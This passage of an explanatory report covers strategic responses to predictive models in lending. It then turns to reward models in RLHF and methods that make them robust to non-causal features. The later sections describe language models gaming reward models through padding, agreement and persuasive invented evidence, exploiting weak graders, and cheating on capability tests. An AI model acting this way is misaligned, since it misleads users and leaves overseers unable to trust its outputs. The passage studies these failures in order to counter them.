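The feedback can also make a poor model look good. In a credit-scoring simulation in *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025), a model trained to minimise performative risk reached accuracy of up to 100% when the feedback was strong, by predicting an outcome that its own deployment brought about for everyone. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) cites work showing that heavy reliance on a model's predictions raises its false-positive rate if it later trains on the cases it predicted. In other settings, predictions prevent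 the predicted outcomes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that an effective early-warning system for school dropouts should make the pupils it flags less likely to drop out.

### Learning the effect of a prediction

To anticipate the feedback, the bank needs to know

M(x, ŷ) = the average outcome for people with features x if the bank set their prediction to ŷ

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues propose training a second model on both the features and the recorded prediction, which requires the bank to have stored its prediction for each borrower. Even then, the data may not reveal the prediction's effect. In the example, the old model gave everyone with the same income the same prediction, so its records fit the true equation and "default = 0.7 − 0.1 × income" equally well. If a new model predicts 40% at an income of 5, the true equation gives a default rate of 30%, while the other gives 20%.

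Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three situations in which the data are enough to tell such equations apart:

- The old predictions were partly random. If the bank randomly assigned predictions of 15% and 25% to people with an income of 5, default rates of 17.5% and 22.5% would reveal the effect of ½. For each applicant, the old model must have had some chance of giving any prediction that the new model might give.
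- The old model was more complex than the direct relation between features and outcome. Suppose income affects default in a straight line, but the old model's predictions followed a curve. If default rates curve half as strongly, the curvature must come from the predictions, with an effect of ½.
- The old model sorted people into a few classes. If default jumps by six percentage points at the income where the interest rate changes, the higher rate probably caused the jump, because income itself changes smoothly there.

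The last two situations also require the effects of the features and the prediction to be additive. If a high interest rate harms low earners more than high earners, a jump at the cut-off reveals its effect only on people near the cut-off. The second situation depends on an even stronger assumption about the shape of the features' effects. A bank that wrongly assumes income has a linear effect will mistake any curvature in that effect for an effect of its predictions.

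Random predictions need the fewest assumptions but are the hardest to use in lending, because lenders would have to charge similar people different interest rates by chance. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues say that regulatory requirements currently rule this out. In their tests, which used real census features and simulated effects, adding the recorded prediction as an input increased errors when none of the three conditions held. When one of them held, the models remained accurate after the deployed model changed.

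The analysis assumes that applicants don't change their features in response to the model, which is a serious limitation for a bank whose applicants do. If applicants raise their incomes just enough to qualify for the low interest rate, people just above the cut-off may have different backgrounds from people just below it. The jump in default rates at the cut-off would then reflect both the interest rate and the difference in backgrounds.

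### Borrowers who stay away

Interest rates also affect who borrows. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) simulates a lender whose safer customers are more sensitive to the cost of borrowing, so high rates leave it with riskier ones. The mix of borrowers changes in this simulation, but the default rate at each risk score stays the same, so a correctly fitted model can still predict defaults accurately.

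The distortion is harder to handle if whether people borrow depends on something the bank can't see. In the original table of six applicants, C and F have supportive families who might lend them the money instead. If both turn down an expensive loan, the repayment rate among borrowers who earn 5 falls from two thirds to one half. Income still causes repayment and nobody has changed their income, but the borrowers at each income now have weaker backgrounds on average.

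### Choosing the best applicants

Lenders and colleges usually care about the outcomes of the people they accept, not of everyone who applies. Vo and colleagues show in *Causal Strategic Learning with Competitive Selection* that this gives such decision makers a reason to depart from the causal coefficients. The paper divides the average outcome of accepted applicants into what those applicants would have achieved anyway and how much they improved in response to the selection rule, and the feature weights affect both parts.

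Vo and colleagues assume that all applicants respond alike, that the first part rises linearly with the weights, and that the vector of weights has a length of at most 1. The best weights are then proportional to

s + γ · EE<sup>T</sup>θ*

The vector s measures how much each weight improves the starting quality of the people accepted. The rest of the formula describes applicants' improvement, where γ is how much they care about the decision, EE<sup>T</sup> is how far their features move, and θ* is the vector of causal coefficients.

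Suppose a higher weight on either income or education selects applicants with better starting quality, so that s is (0.5, 0.5). Only income can improve repayment, so the improvement term is (0.5, 0). The sum is (1, 0.5), and scaling it to length 1 gives weights of about 0.89 on income and 0.45 on education. Compared with using income alone, these weights raise the average capacity of accepted applicants by 0.12, even though applicants improve by 0.05 less.

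The bank therefore benefits from rewarding education, but applicants with high incomes and little education are less likely to get loans. Vo and colleagues suggest that a regulator could require rules to keep a positive incentive for improvement. In the example, the bank's preferred rule already does so, so the regulation would not remove education from the rule.

### Learning from accepted applicants only

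Selection also distorts estimates of the causal coefficients. The bank in the earlier example, which lent only to people with incomes of at least 6, estimated a coefficient of 0.5 instead of 1 because the rule with the higher weight brought in borrowers with weaker backgrounds.

Vo and colleagues keep the accepted groups comparable by selecting applicants by rank. The decision maker compares two rounds whose weights all differ by the same factor. If everyone responds equally, the ranking stays the same, so the accepted groups have the same backgrounds on average. Any difference in their average outcomes then comes from the change in their features.

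In that example, applicants had baselines of −1, 0 or +1. If the bank instead lends to the top third of applicants in each round, it always selects those with a baseline of +1. Their average income and capacity are 6 and 6.5 when the weight is 1, and 7 and 7.5 when it is 2. Both averages rise by one, so the bank recovers the true coefficient. With several features, it needs several such pairs of rounds, because each pair shifts the features in only one direction.

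This method fails if some applicants can respond more than others, because the applicants' ranks then change. Competing for a fixed number of loans also has a drawback, since everyone worked to raise their income but the same third of applicants got the loans.

Competition between lenders creates another problem. Suppose that in the second round, a rival attracts all the applicants with a baseline of +1, and the bank lends to those with a baseline of 0 instead. Its borrowers then have an average income of 6 and an average capacity of 6. Compared with the first round, average income is unchanged but average capacity has fallen by half a point, which no coefficient on income can explain.

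Vo and colleagues therefore want a regulator to make all the decision makers select by rank and rescale their weights in the same rounds. This protocol also assumes that applicants have the same preferences between decision makers, which is unlikely if one lender has a branch nearby or a better app.

Scarcity also makes false reports harder to prevent. *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (2020) finds a simple optimal audit policy when everyone above a threshold qualifies, but good policies are harder to find when only a fixed number of people can qualify. Deciding whether any audit policy would make everyone truthful can be computationally intractable even with two applicants.

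### Incentives depend on costs as well as features

In Miller and colleagues' earlier example of study (X), knowledge (Y) and an exam mark (Z), a score based only on a non-causal feature can still encourage improvement. In their equations, knowledge equals study plus noise, and the mark equals knowledge plus noise. The score is the mark alone. If a pupil changes their study by a and their mark by b, Miller and colleagues let the cost be

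½ (C<sub>11</sub>a² + 2C<sub>12</sub>ab + C<sub>22</sub>b²)

With C<sub>11</sub> = 1.25, C<sub>12</sub> = −0.5 and C<sub>22</sub> = 1, this becomes ½(1.25a² − ab + b²). The negative middle term means that changing both together costs less than changing each separately. The pupil maximises b minus this cost, which gives two conditions:

a = 0.4b

b = 1 + 0.5a

The solution is a = 0.5 and b = 1.25. Study rises by 0.5, so knowledge also rises by 0.5, although the score uses only a non-causal feature. A pupil who raised only the mark would gain 1 point at a cost of 0.5, for a net benefit of 0.5. Also studying raises both the cost and the net benefit to 0.625.

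If C<sub>12</sub> is +0.5 instead, studying and raising the mark compete for the pupil's time. The mark still rises by 1.25, but study and knowledge fall by 0.5. The features, the causal graph and the score are the same in both cases, so knowing them is not enough to tell whether the score encourages improvement.

The mark, a non-causal feature, is useful as an incentive mainly when nobody can observe study. With the original costs, a score that rewarded study directly would raise study and knowledge by 1, twice as much as rewarding the mark does, and would cost the pupil only 0.5. Rewarding the mark also makes predictions less accurate unless the examiner corrects for the pupil's response, because marks rise by 0.75 more than knowledge does.

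Yan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming that joint changes take less effort. In their model, extra study raises the mark through knowledge, and pupils take this into account. Pupils have a limited amount of effort, and the effort needed to change study and the mark is the sum of the squared changes. If each unit of knowledge adds three points to the mark, rewarding the mark achieves 95% of the greatest possible improvement. If each unit adds only a third of a point, rewarding the mark achieves 32%, because pupils put most of their effort into raising the mark directly.

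A lender could use this idea by scoring applicants on whether their landlords confirm that they have paid their rent on time. A good record is partly an effect of having enough money. If applicants can't buy or forge a good record, the easiest way to get one may be to become better able to pay. Yan and colleagues show that using effects of the outcome can create a trade-off between accuracy and improvement. If there are no hidden common causes and the features include no effects of the outcome, the rule based on the direct causes is best for both.

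### Matching the repair to the distortion

The right repair depends on whether the bank has recorded the wrong thing, cannot separate two effects in its data, or has chosen a rule that creates the wrong incentives.

| Distortion | Better measurement | Randomised deployment | Different model |
|---|---|---|---|
| False reports | Verify incomes and audit claims | Does not separate real changes from lies | Put less weight on claims that are hard to check |
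| Predictions that change outcomes | Store every prediction | Vary predictions or interest rates, where the law allows | Include the prediction as an input |
| Outcomes seen only for borrowers | Find out how rejected applicants repaid elsewhere | Lend to a small random sample of applicants | Select by rank and rescale the weights, if everyone responds alike |
| Competition between lenders | Record which applicants chose a rival | Works only if lenders coordinate | Select by rank under a common protocol |
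| Costs that favour gaming | Measure which changes are easy to make | Test which rules raise the true outcome | Reward a cause, or an effect that is hard to fake |

Where false reports are common, measurement has to come first, because false reports bias the results of randomised rules. Random variation also can't fix a rule with the wrong incentives. It can show that rewarding a feature makes repayment worse, but the bank still has to stop rewarding that feature.

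A single lender can make most of these changes, but it can't randomise interest rates if regulators forbid it, or stop a rival from changing its rules halfway through an experiment. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) also gives a reason to test a repair's performative risk as well as its distance from the stable model. In one of its lending simulations, two correction methods came similarly close to the stable model, but one had a higher performative risk, equal to that of a baseline that used only accepted applicants.

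## Causal and invariant training of reward models that grade AI outputs

The party that responds to a predictive model can also be an AI system. Companies that build chatbots cannot write down a formula for a good answer, so they train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer. They then train the language model that writes the chatbot's answers to score well on the reward model. If people slightly favour long answers, neat formatting or agreement with their own views, the reward model learns this preference and the language model learns to produce more of these features. When the features don't make an answer better, they are non-causal, like the certificates in the loan example.

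### How a language model learns to game a reward model

The usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps:

1. People read pairs of answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer.
2. The developer fits a reward model r so that the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>).
3. The developer adjusts the language model to maximise its average reward minus β times its KL divergence from the original model.

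The KL term limits how far the language model can move from its original behaviour. It works like an applicant's cost of changing features, and a small β corresponds to a large manipulation budget. The best language model under this objective has a simple form:

new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × e<sup>reward/β</sup>

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia. One answer gives Canberra, and another gives Canberra plus a paragraph on the city's history. If people choose the longer answer 60% of the time, its reward is 0.41 higher. If the two answers were equally likely before this training and β is 0.1, the trained model gives the longer one 98% of the time. This can happen without the model having any information about how the reward model works, because training reinforces whatever scores well.

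Length can earn reward even if raters don't care about it. In a simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a hidden common cause, the user's engagement, makes answers both better and longer. The reward model sees an answer's length and a noisy estimate of its content quality. To put invented numbers on this, let quality be engagement plus some variation, length be engagement plus other variation, and the estimate be quality plus an error. If these four independent parts each have a variance of 1, a regression gives

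predicted quality = 0.6 × estimated content + 0.2 × length

Five units of padding then raise the reward by 1 without improving the answer. A reward model that uses only causal features ignores length and gives estimated content a weight of 0.67. Its squared error on the original answers is 0.67 instead of 0.60, a small loss of accuracy if the language model would otherwise pad everything.

Many studies report a reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of answer pairs, such as the benchmark RewardBench. Nobody wrote those answers to please the reward model, so the test is like checking a bank's lending rule on past borrowers who weren't trying to satisfy it. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) describes how learned rewards can be accurate on their training distribution but fail in new situations because they capture the wrong causal structure.

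Researchers test a reward model's resistance to manipulation by optimising against it and then measuring the quality of the resulting answers. They often use a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO for the optimisation. A milder option is best-of-N selection, where the language model writes N answers and the one with the highest reward model score is selected. This exploits only flaws that show up in answers the language model already writes.

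### An invariance penalty

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) penalises a reward model if its scores vary with a chosen non-causal feature Z, such as length. In the paper's causal graph, Z affects some parts of the prompt and answer but not others, and it also directly affects the human preference label because raters are biased. The reward model should use only the parts of the text that Z does not affect.

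Ideally, the short and long answers about Canberra would get the same score. Wang and colleagues consider such matched pairs hard to produce, so they enforce a weaker condition, that scores be independent of Z. They sort answers into bins by length, for example, and minimise

preference loss + λ · Σ MMD(scores in bin m, scores in bin m′)

where the sum covers all pairs of bins. The preference loss is −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), averaged over the training pairs. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures the distance between two distributions. If short answers mostly score 1 and long ones mostly score 2, the penalty pushes the two sets of scores together.

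This condition can remove useful information. Suppose that 80% of long answers are good but only 20% of short ones are. Even if a reward model that marks answers as good or bad could recognise every good answer, it would have to misjudge 30% of answers to give both groups the same distribution of scores. Wang and colleagues also tested a conditional version, which avoids this problem when the labels are accurate by applying the penalty separately to preferred and rejected answers.

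The condition can also remove too little of the bias. If the reward model favours long answers to factual questions and favours short answers to requests for advice just as strongly, the two biases can cancel out across the bins. The penalty is then zero, but a language model can still earn a higher reward by padding every factual answer.

Wang and colleagues tested their method after optimisation with PPO. To create a bias towards agreement, they added "Yes, you are right." to preferred answers with 80% probability and to rejected answers with 20% probability. A language model trained with an ordinary reward model used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers for 92.7% of test prompts. This share fell to 62.6% with the basic penalty and 19.8% with the conditional one. But the users in these prompts had suggested the correct answer, so the phrase was true. The experiment shows that the penalty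 can suppress a known phrase, which is easier than getting a model to contradict a user who is wrong.

Another experiment measured accuracy as well as bias. Language models classified reviews as positive or negative after training on data in which every positive review mentioned a particular concept, such as food. The table shows their average accuracy after PPO, over reviews with and without the concept.

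| Reviews | Ordinary reward model | Basic penalty | Conditional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 70% | 97% | 98% |
| IMDB (films) | 74% | 88% | 59% |
| Amazon (shoes) | 63% | 62% | 83% |

The conditional penalty made the models much less accurate on film reviews, and the basic penalty did not improve accuracy on shoe reviews. Wang and colleagues leave the reasons to future work, so a developer would have to try both penalties. Both reduced the bias in nearly every case, but some of the conditional penalty's reduction on film reviews may be due to the models' worse predictions.

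### Answer pairs that differ in one attribute

An invariance penalty works only for non-causal features that the developer has thought of. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, start from the causal features instead. In their graph, an answer has a few causal attributes, such as factual accuracy and relevance, and an unknown number of non-causal ones. True quality depends only on the question and the causal attributes. Their method, Crome, adds artificial pairs to the training data:

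1. A separate language model lists the causal attributes that matter for a question.
2. It rewrites an answer to make one attribute better or worse while changing as little else as possible. The better version becomes the preferred answer.
3. The researchers attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question and label each pair a tie.

For example, the language model could rewrite the long answer about Canberra to name Melbourne as the capital while keeping the same length and tone. Only accuracy can then explain why one version is better. The researchers could also pair the short and long answers about Canberra with a question about boiling an egg. Neither answers that question, so the two are labelled a tie, and training on the tie teaches the reward model not to reward length alone.

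If Δ is the difference between the two scores in a pair, the reward model minimises

−Σ log σ(Δ) − λ · Σ ½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

The first sum covers the preference pairs and the second covers the ties. With λ set to 1, a tie adds 0.69 to the loss if the scores are equal and 0.81 if they differ by 1.

A reward model could satisfy every such tie by ignoring length in irrelevant answers while still rewarding it in relevant ones. Srivastava and colleagues also tried ties under the original question, rewriting the worse answer to match the content of the better one. That version did best on reWordBench, which tests reward models on paraphrases and irrelevant additions, while ties under unrelated questions did best on RewardBench.

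They also prove that, in an idealised model, the error in the estimated effects of the attributes grows only with the logarithm of the number of non-causal attributes. The proof assumes that each edit perfectly changes one attribute and leaves the others alone, but in practice making an answer clearer may also make it longer.

Crome raised the accuracy of one reward model on the fixed pairs in RewardBench from 81.2% to 87.8%. RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs, reached 82.5%. Most of the gain over RRM came from questions about safety and reasoning. On difficult chat questions, Crome was up to 3.3 percentage points less accurate than RRM in some settings.

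Srivastava and colleagues also had each reward model choose the best of several answers (best-of-N selection) and used GPT-4 to compare the choices. With 4 answers to choose from, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice in 28% of cases and the ordinary reward model's in 14%, and the rest were ties. With 32 answers, the figures were 45% and 22%. Crome won about twice as often as it lost in both cases, so stronger selection neither reduced nor increased its relative advantage. GPT-4 may share some of the biases of human raters, but Crome also did better on maths problems with known answers, which can be graded without a judge.

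### Separating features inside the reward model

Two methods from 2026 build the separation of causal from non-causal features into the reward model or its training signal. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a prompt and answer contain causal factors z<sub>c</sub> and non-causal factors z<sub>n</sub>. An ordinary reward model uses both. The paper's model, CausalRM, splits its internal representation of the text into these two parts and calculates the reward from z<sub>c</sub> alone. The short and long answers about Canberra should then have the same z<sub>c</sub> but different z<sub>n</sub>, and so get the same reward.

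A second predictor, the adversary, tries to predict people's preferences from z<sub>n</sub>, while the rest of the model tries to make this impossible. The full objective is to minimise

L<sub>pref</sub> + λ<sub>1</sub>K<sub>c</sub> + λ<sub>2</sub>L<sub>rec</sub> + λ<sub>3</sub>K<sub>n</sub> − λ<sub>4</sub>L<sub>adv</sub>

L<sub>pref</sub> is the preference loss, K<sub>c</sub> and K<sub>n</sub> limit how much information each part holds, and L<sub>rec</sub> is the error in reconstructing the original representation from both parts. The adversary minimises its loss, L<sub>adv</sub>, while the rest of the model is trained to increase it.

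This objective does not identify causes, however. If raters favour long answers, length helps predict their preferences, so the objective favours encoding length in z<sub>c</sub>, and the adversary removes it from z<sub>n</sub>. The objective therefore does not guarantee protection against such features, and any protection is an empirical finding.

Yang and colleagues added a stock opening phrase to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones in the training data, then added it at random to both kinds of answer in the test data. Compared with training on clean data, accuracy fell by 11.4 points for an ordinary reward model and by 1.7 points for CausalRM.

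Their maths experiments show why accuracy on fixed pairs poorly predicts what happens under optimisation. In the next table, "familiar" problems are those from the same datasets as the training data. InfoRM and GoalRM are earlier methods also designed to keep irrelevant information out of the reward.

| Reward model | Fixed pairs, familiar | Fixed pairs, new | Answers after PPO, familiar | Answers after PPO, new |
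|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 83.0% | 67.8% | 83.1% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 82.5% | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 82.2% | 72.5% | 88.5% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 85.6% | 74.0% | 89.6% |

InfoRM was at most two points less accurate than the ordinary reward model on fixed pairs, but the language model trained against it got far fewer problems right and often left solutions unfinished or omitted the required format for the final answer. GoalRM was slightly less accurate than the ordinary reward model on new pairs but clearly better after optimisation. CausalRM had the best average in every column, though it was 1.8 points less accurate than the ordinary reward model on fixed pairs from MATH, one of the familiar datasets.

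Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, assume that the user's intention and a set of unrelated stylistic factors together produce an answer. They train a decoder to reconstruct the prompt from the answer alone. The reconstruction error s is low if the answer reflects what the user asked. They then minimise

−Σ log σ( r<sub>p</sub> − r<sub>q</sub> + k(s<sub>p</sub> − s<sub>q</sub>) )

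where p is the preferred answer and q the rejected one. The resulting reward equals the ordinary reward minus k · s. Suppose that people like two answers equally, but one is about Canberra and has an s of 1, while the other drifts into a description of Sydney's beaches and has an s of 3. If k is ½, the answer about Canberra scores one point higher.

The decoder cannot detect false answers, because a reply that wrongly names Sydney is just as relevant as one that names Canberra. It picked the original answer over a stylistic rewrite 87.7% of the time but did no better than chance at telling preferred answers from rejected ones. It can also treat a refusal of a dangerous request as irrelevant, so Lu and colleagues switch the adjustment off when the preferred answer looks much less relevant than the rejected one. The method raised RewardBench accuracy from 83.2% to 86.8%. In best-of-N selection,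 it chose shorter answers that won more often in comparisons that adjust for length.

### Removing one bias can strengthen another

A language model that can no longer gain from length may exploit something else. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, study how this happens. In a simple case, the features of the original model's answers follow a normal distribution and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Training then changes the average features by

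shift = Σw / β

where w holds the reward's weights and the matrix Σ holds the variances and covariances of the features. Borrowers in the earlier simulation also shifted each feature in proportion to its weight, but here a weight on one feature can move another.

If the developer removes a weight of 0.2 on length, when β is 0.1 and length has a variance of 1, answers become two units shorter. If expressions of doubt take up space, shorter answers also sound more confident. With a covariance of −0.5 between length and confidence, average confidence rises by one unit, even though the weight on confidence has not changed. In a language model where length and confidence are unrelated, average confidence stays the same. The reward model's accuracy on fixed pairs is identical in both cases, so it cannot be used to tell them apart.

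Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this result. The same correction to the same reward model can improve or worsen answers, depending on which language model trains against it. No score computed on a fixed set of answers can show which will happen, even if the score uses the true quality of every answer in the set.

They also produced the effect in a small language model by penalising length in its reward. At the highest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens (words or parts of words), and average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. A developer who checked only length and the multiple-choice test would have thought the correction had worked. Because the experiment used a crude penalty rather than one of the causal methods, it shows that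 the problem can occur but not that those methods cause it.

They also tested a published correction that removes the overall relation between reward and length. On one set of prompts, the average strength of the correlation fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the five corrected reward models favoured shorter answers, three of them with a stronger correlation than before. With one reward model, the correction lowered the accuracy of best-of-N selection on maths problems by 3.6 points. Wang and colleagues' penalty also compares scores across prompts, so it could hide the same problem.

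Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases, including those by Wang and colleagues and by Srivastava and colleagues. None reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without strengthening another or lowering quality. Lamparth and colleagues recommend optimising against the corrected reward and then measuring correctness, length, confidence and agreement with the user. A good result would still cover only the features measured.

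### Errors in detecting a causal feature

Choosing the right features does not help if the reward model measures them poorly. It can observe only signs of factual accuracy in the text, just as a bank may see reported income instead of true income. The earlier regression shows what a language model can gain from each kind of change.

| Change to the answer | Reward using length | Causal-only reward | True quality |
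|---|---|---|---|
| Improve the content by one unit | +0.60 | +0.67 | +1 |
| Make the content look one unit better | +0.60 | +0.67 | 0 |
| Add one unit of length | +0.20 | 0 | 0 |

Dropping length from the reward model removes the reward for padding but slightly increases the reward for content that only looks better. If inflating the model's estimate of quality is easier than improving the answer, the language model will mostly learn to inflate the estimate.

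Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which a weak language model graded answers against a list of quality criteria while another model was trained to satisfy that grader. A panel of stronger judges rejected 39% of the criteria that the grader newly credited at first, and 65% by the end of training. The trained model had learned, for example, to satisfy only part of a criterion or to hint at content that it should have stated. Choosing better causal features would not have prevented this, because the grader misjudged whether the answers had them. Models also exploit errors in tests of their abilities. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol can complete half of software tasks that take people about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, or over 270 hours if it counts as success. METR considers neither figure robust.

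### Causes of approval and causes of quality

The loan example also differs from RLHF in what the model predicts. A bank eventually learns whether a borrower repaid, and a persuasive applicant can't turn a default into a repayment. A reward model predicts human approval, which persuasion can change directly.

Suppose a language model gets half of its answers right. Raters approve of 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, which is 55% of all answers. The model then learns to support every answer with carefully selected evidence, and raters approve of 90% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones. Overall approval rises to 80%, but half of the answers are still wrong.

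An experiment that added such evidence to randomly chosen answers would find that it raises approval by 25 points. Randomised rules and instruments would therefore identify persuasion as a causal feature, because approval is the outcome in the data. Even with an accurate causal estimate, a language model trained to maximise approval would become more persuasive without becoming more reliable.

Lamparth and colleagues cite several studies that suggest this happens in practice. Agreement with the user's beliefs is among the best predictors of which answer people prefer. Raters notice fewer factual errors in assertive text, and this holds when researchers deliberately vary how assertive the text is. In one study, language models trained with RLHF learned to defend wrong answers with invented or selective evidence, which increased human approval but barely changed accuracy.

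The direct arrow from length to the preference label in Wang and colleagues' graph represents this kind of influence. But preference data can't show which causes of approval also cause quality, so someone has to decide. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the "true" causal relations are the ones that whoever applies the method believes to be true. This is difficult to judge because the same feature can be harmless padding in one answer and useful detail in another, and agreeing with the AI's user is the right response when that user is correct.

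Making the distinction from data requires a measure of quality that doesn't depend on persuading a rater, such as the known solutions in Yang and colleagues' maths experiments. Such measures are much harder to find for open-ended advice or essays, where developers rely most on reward models.
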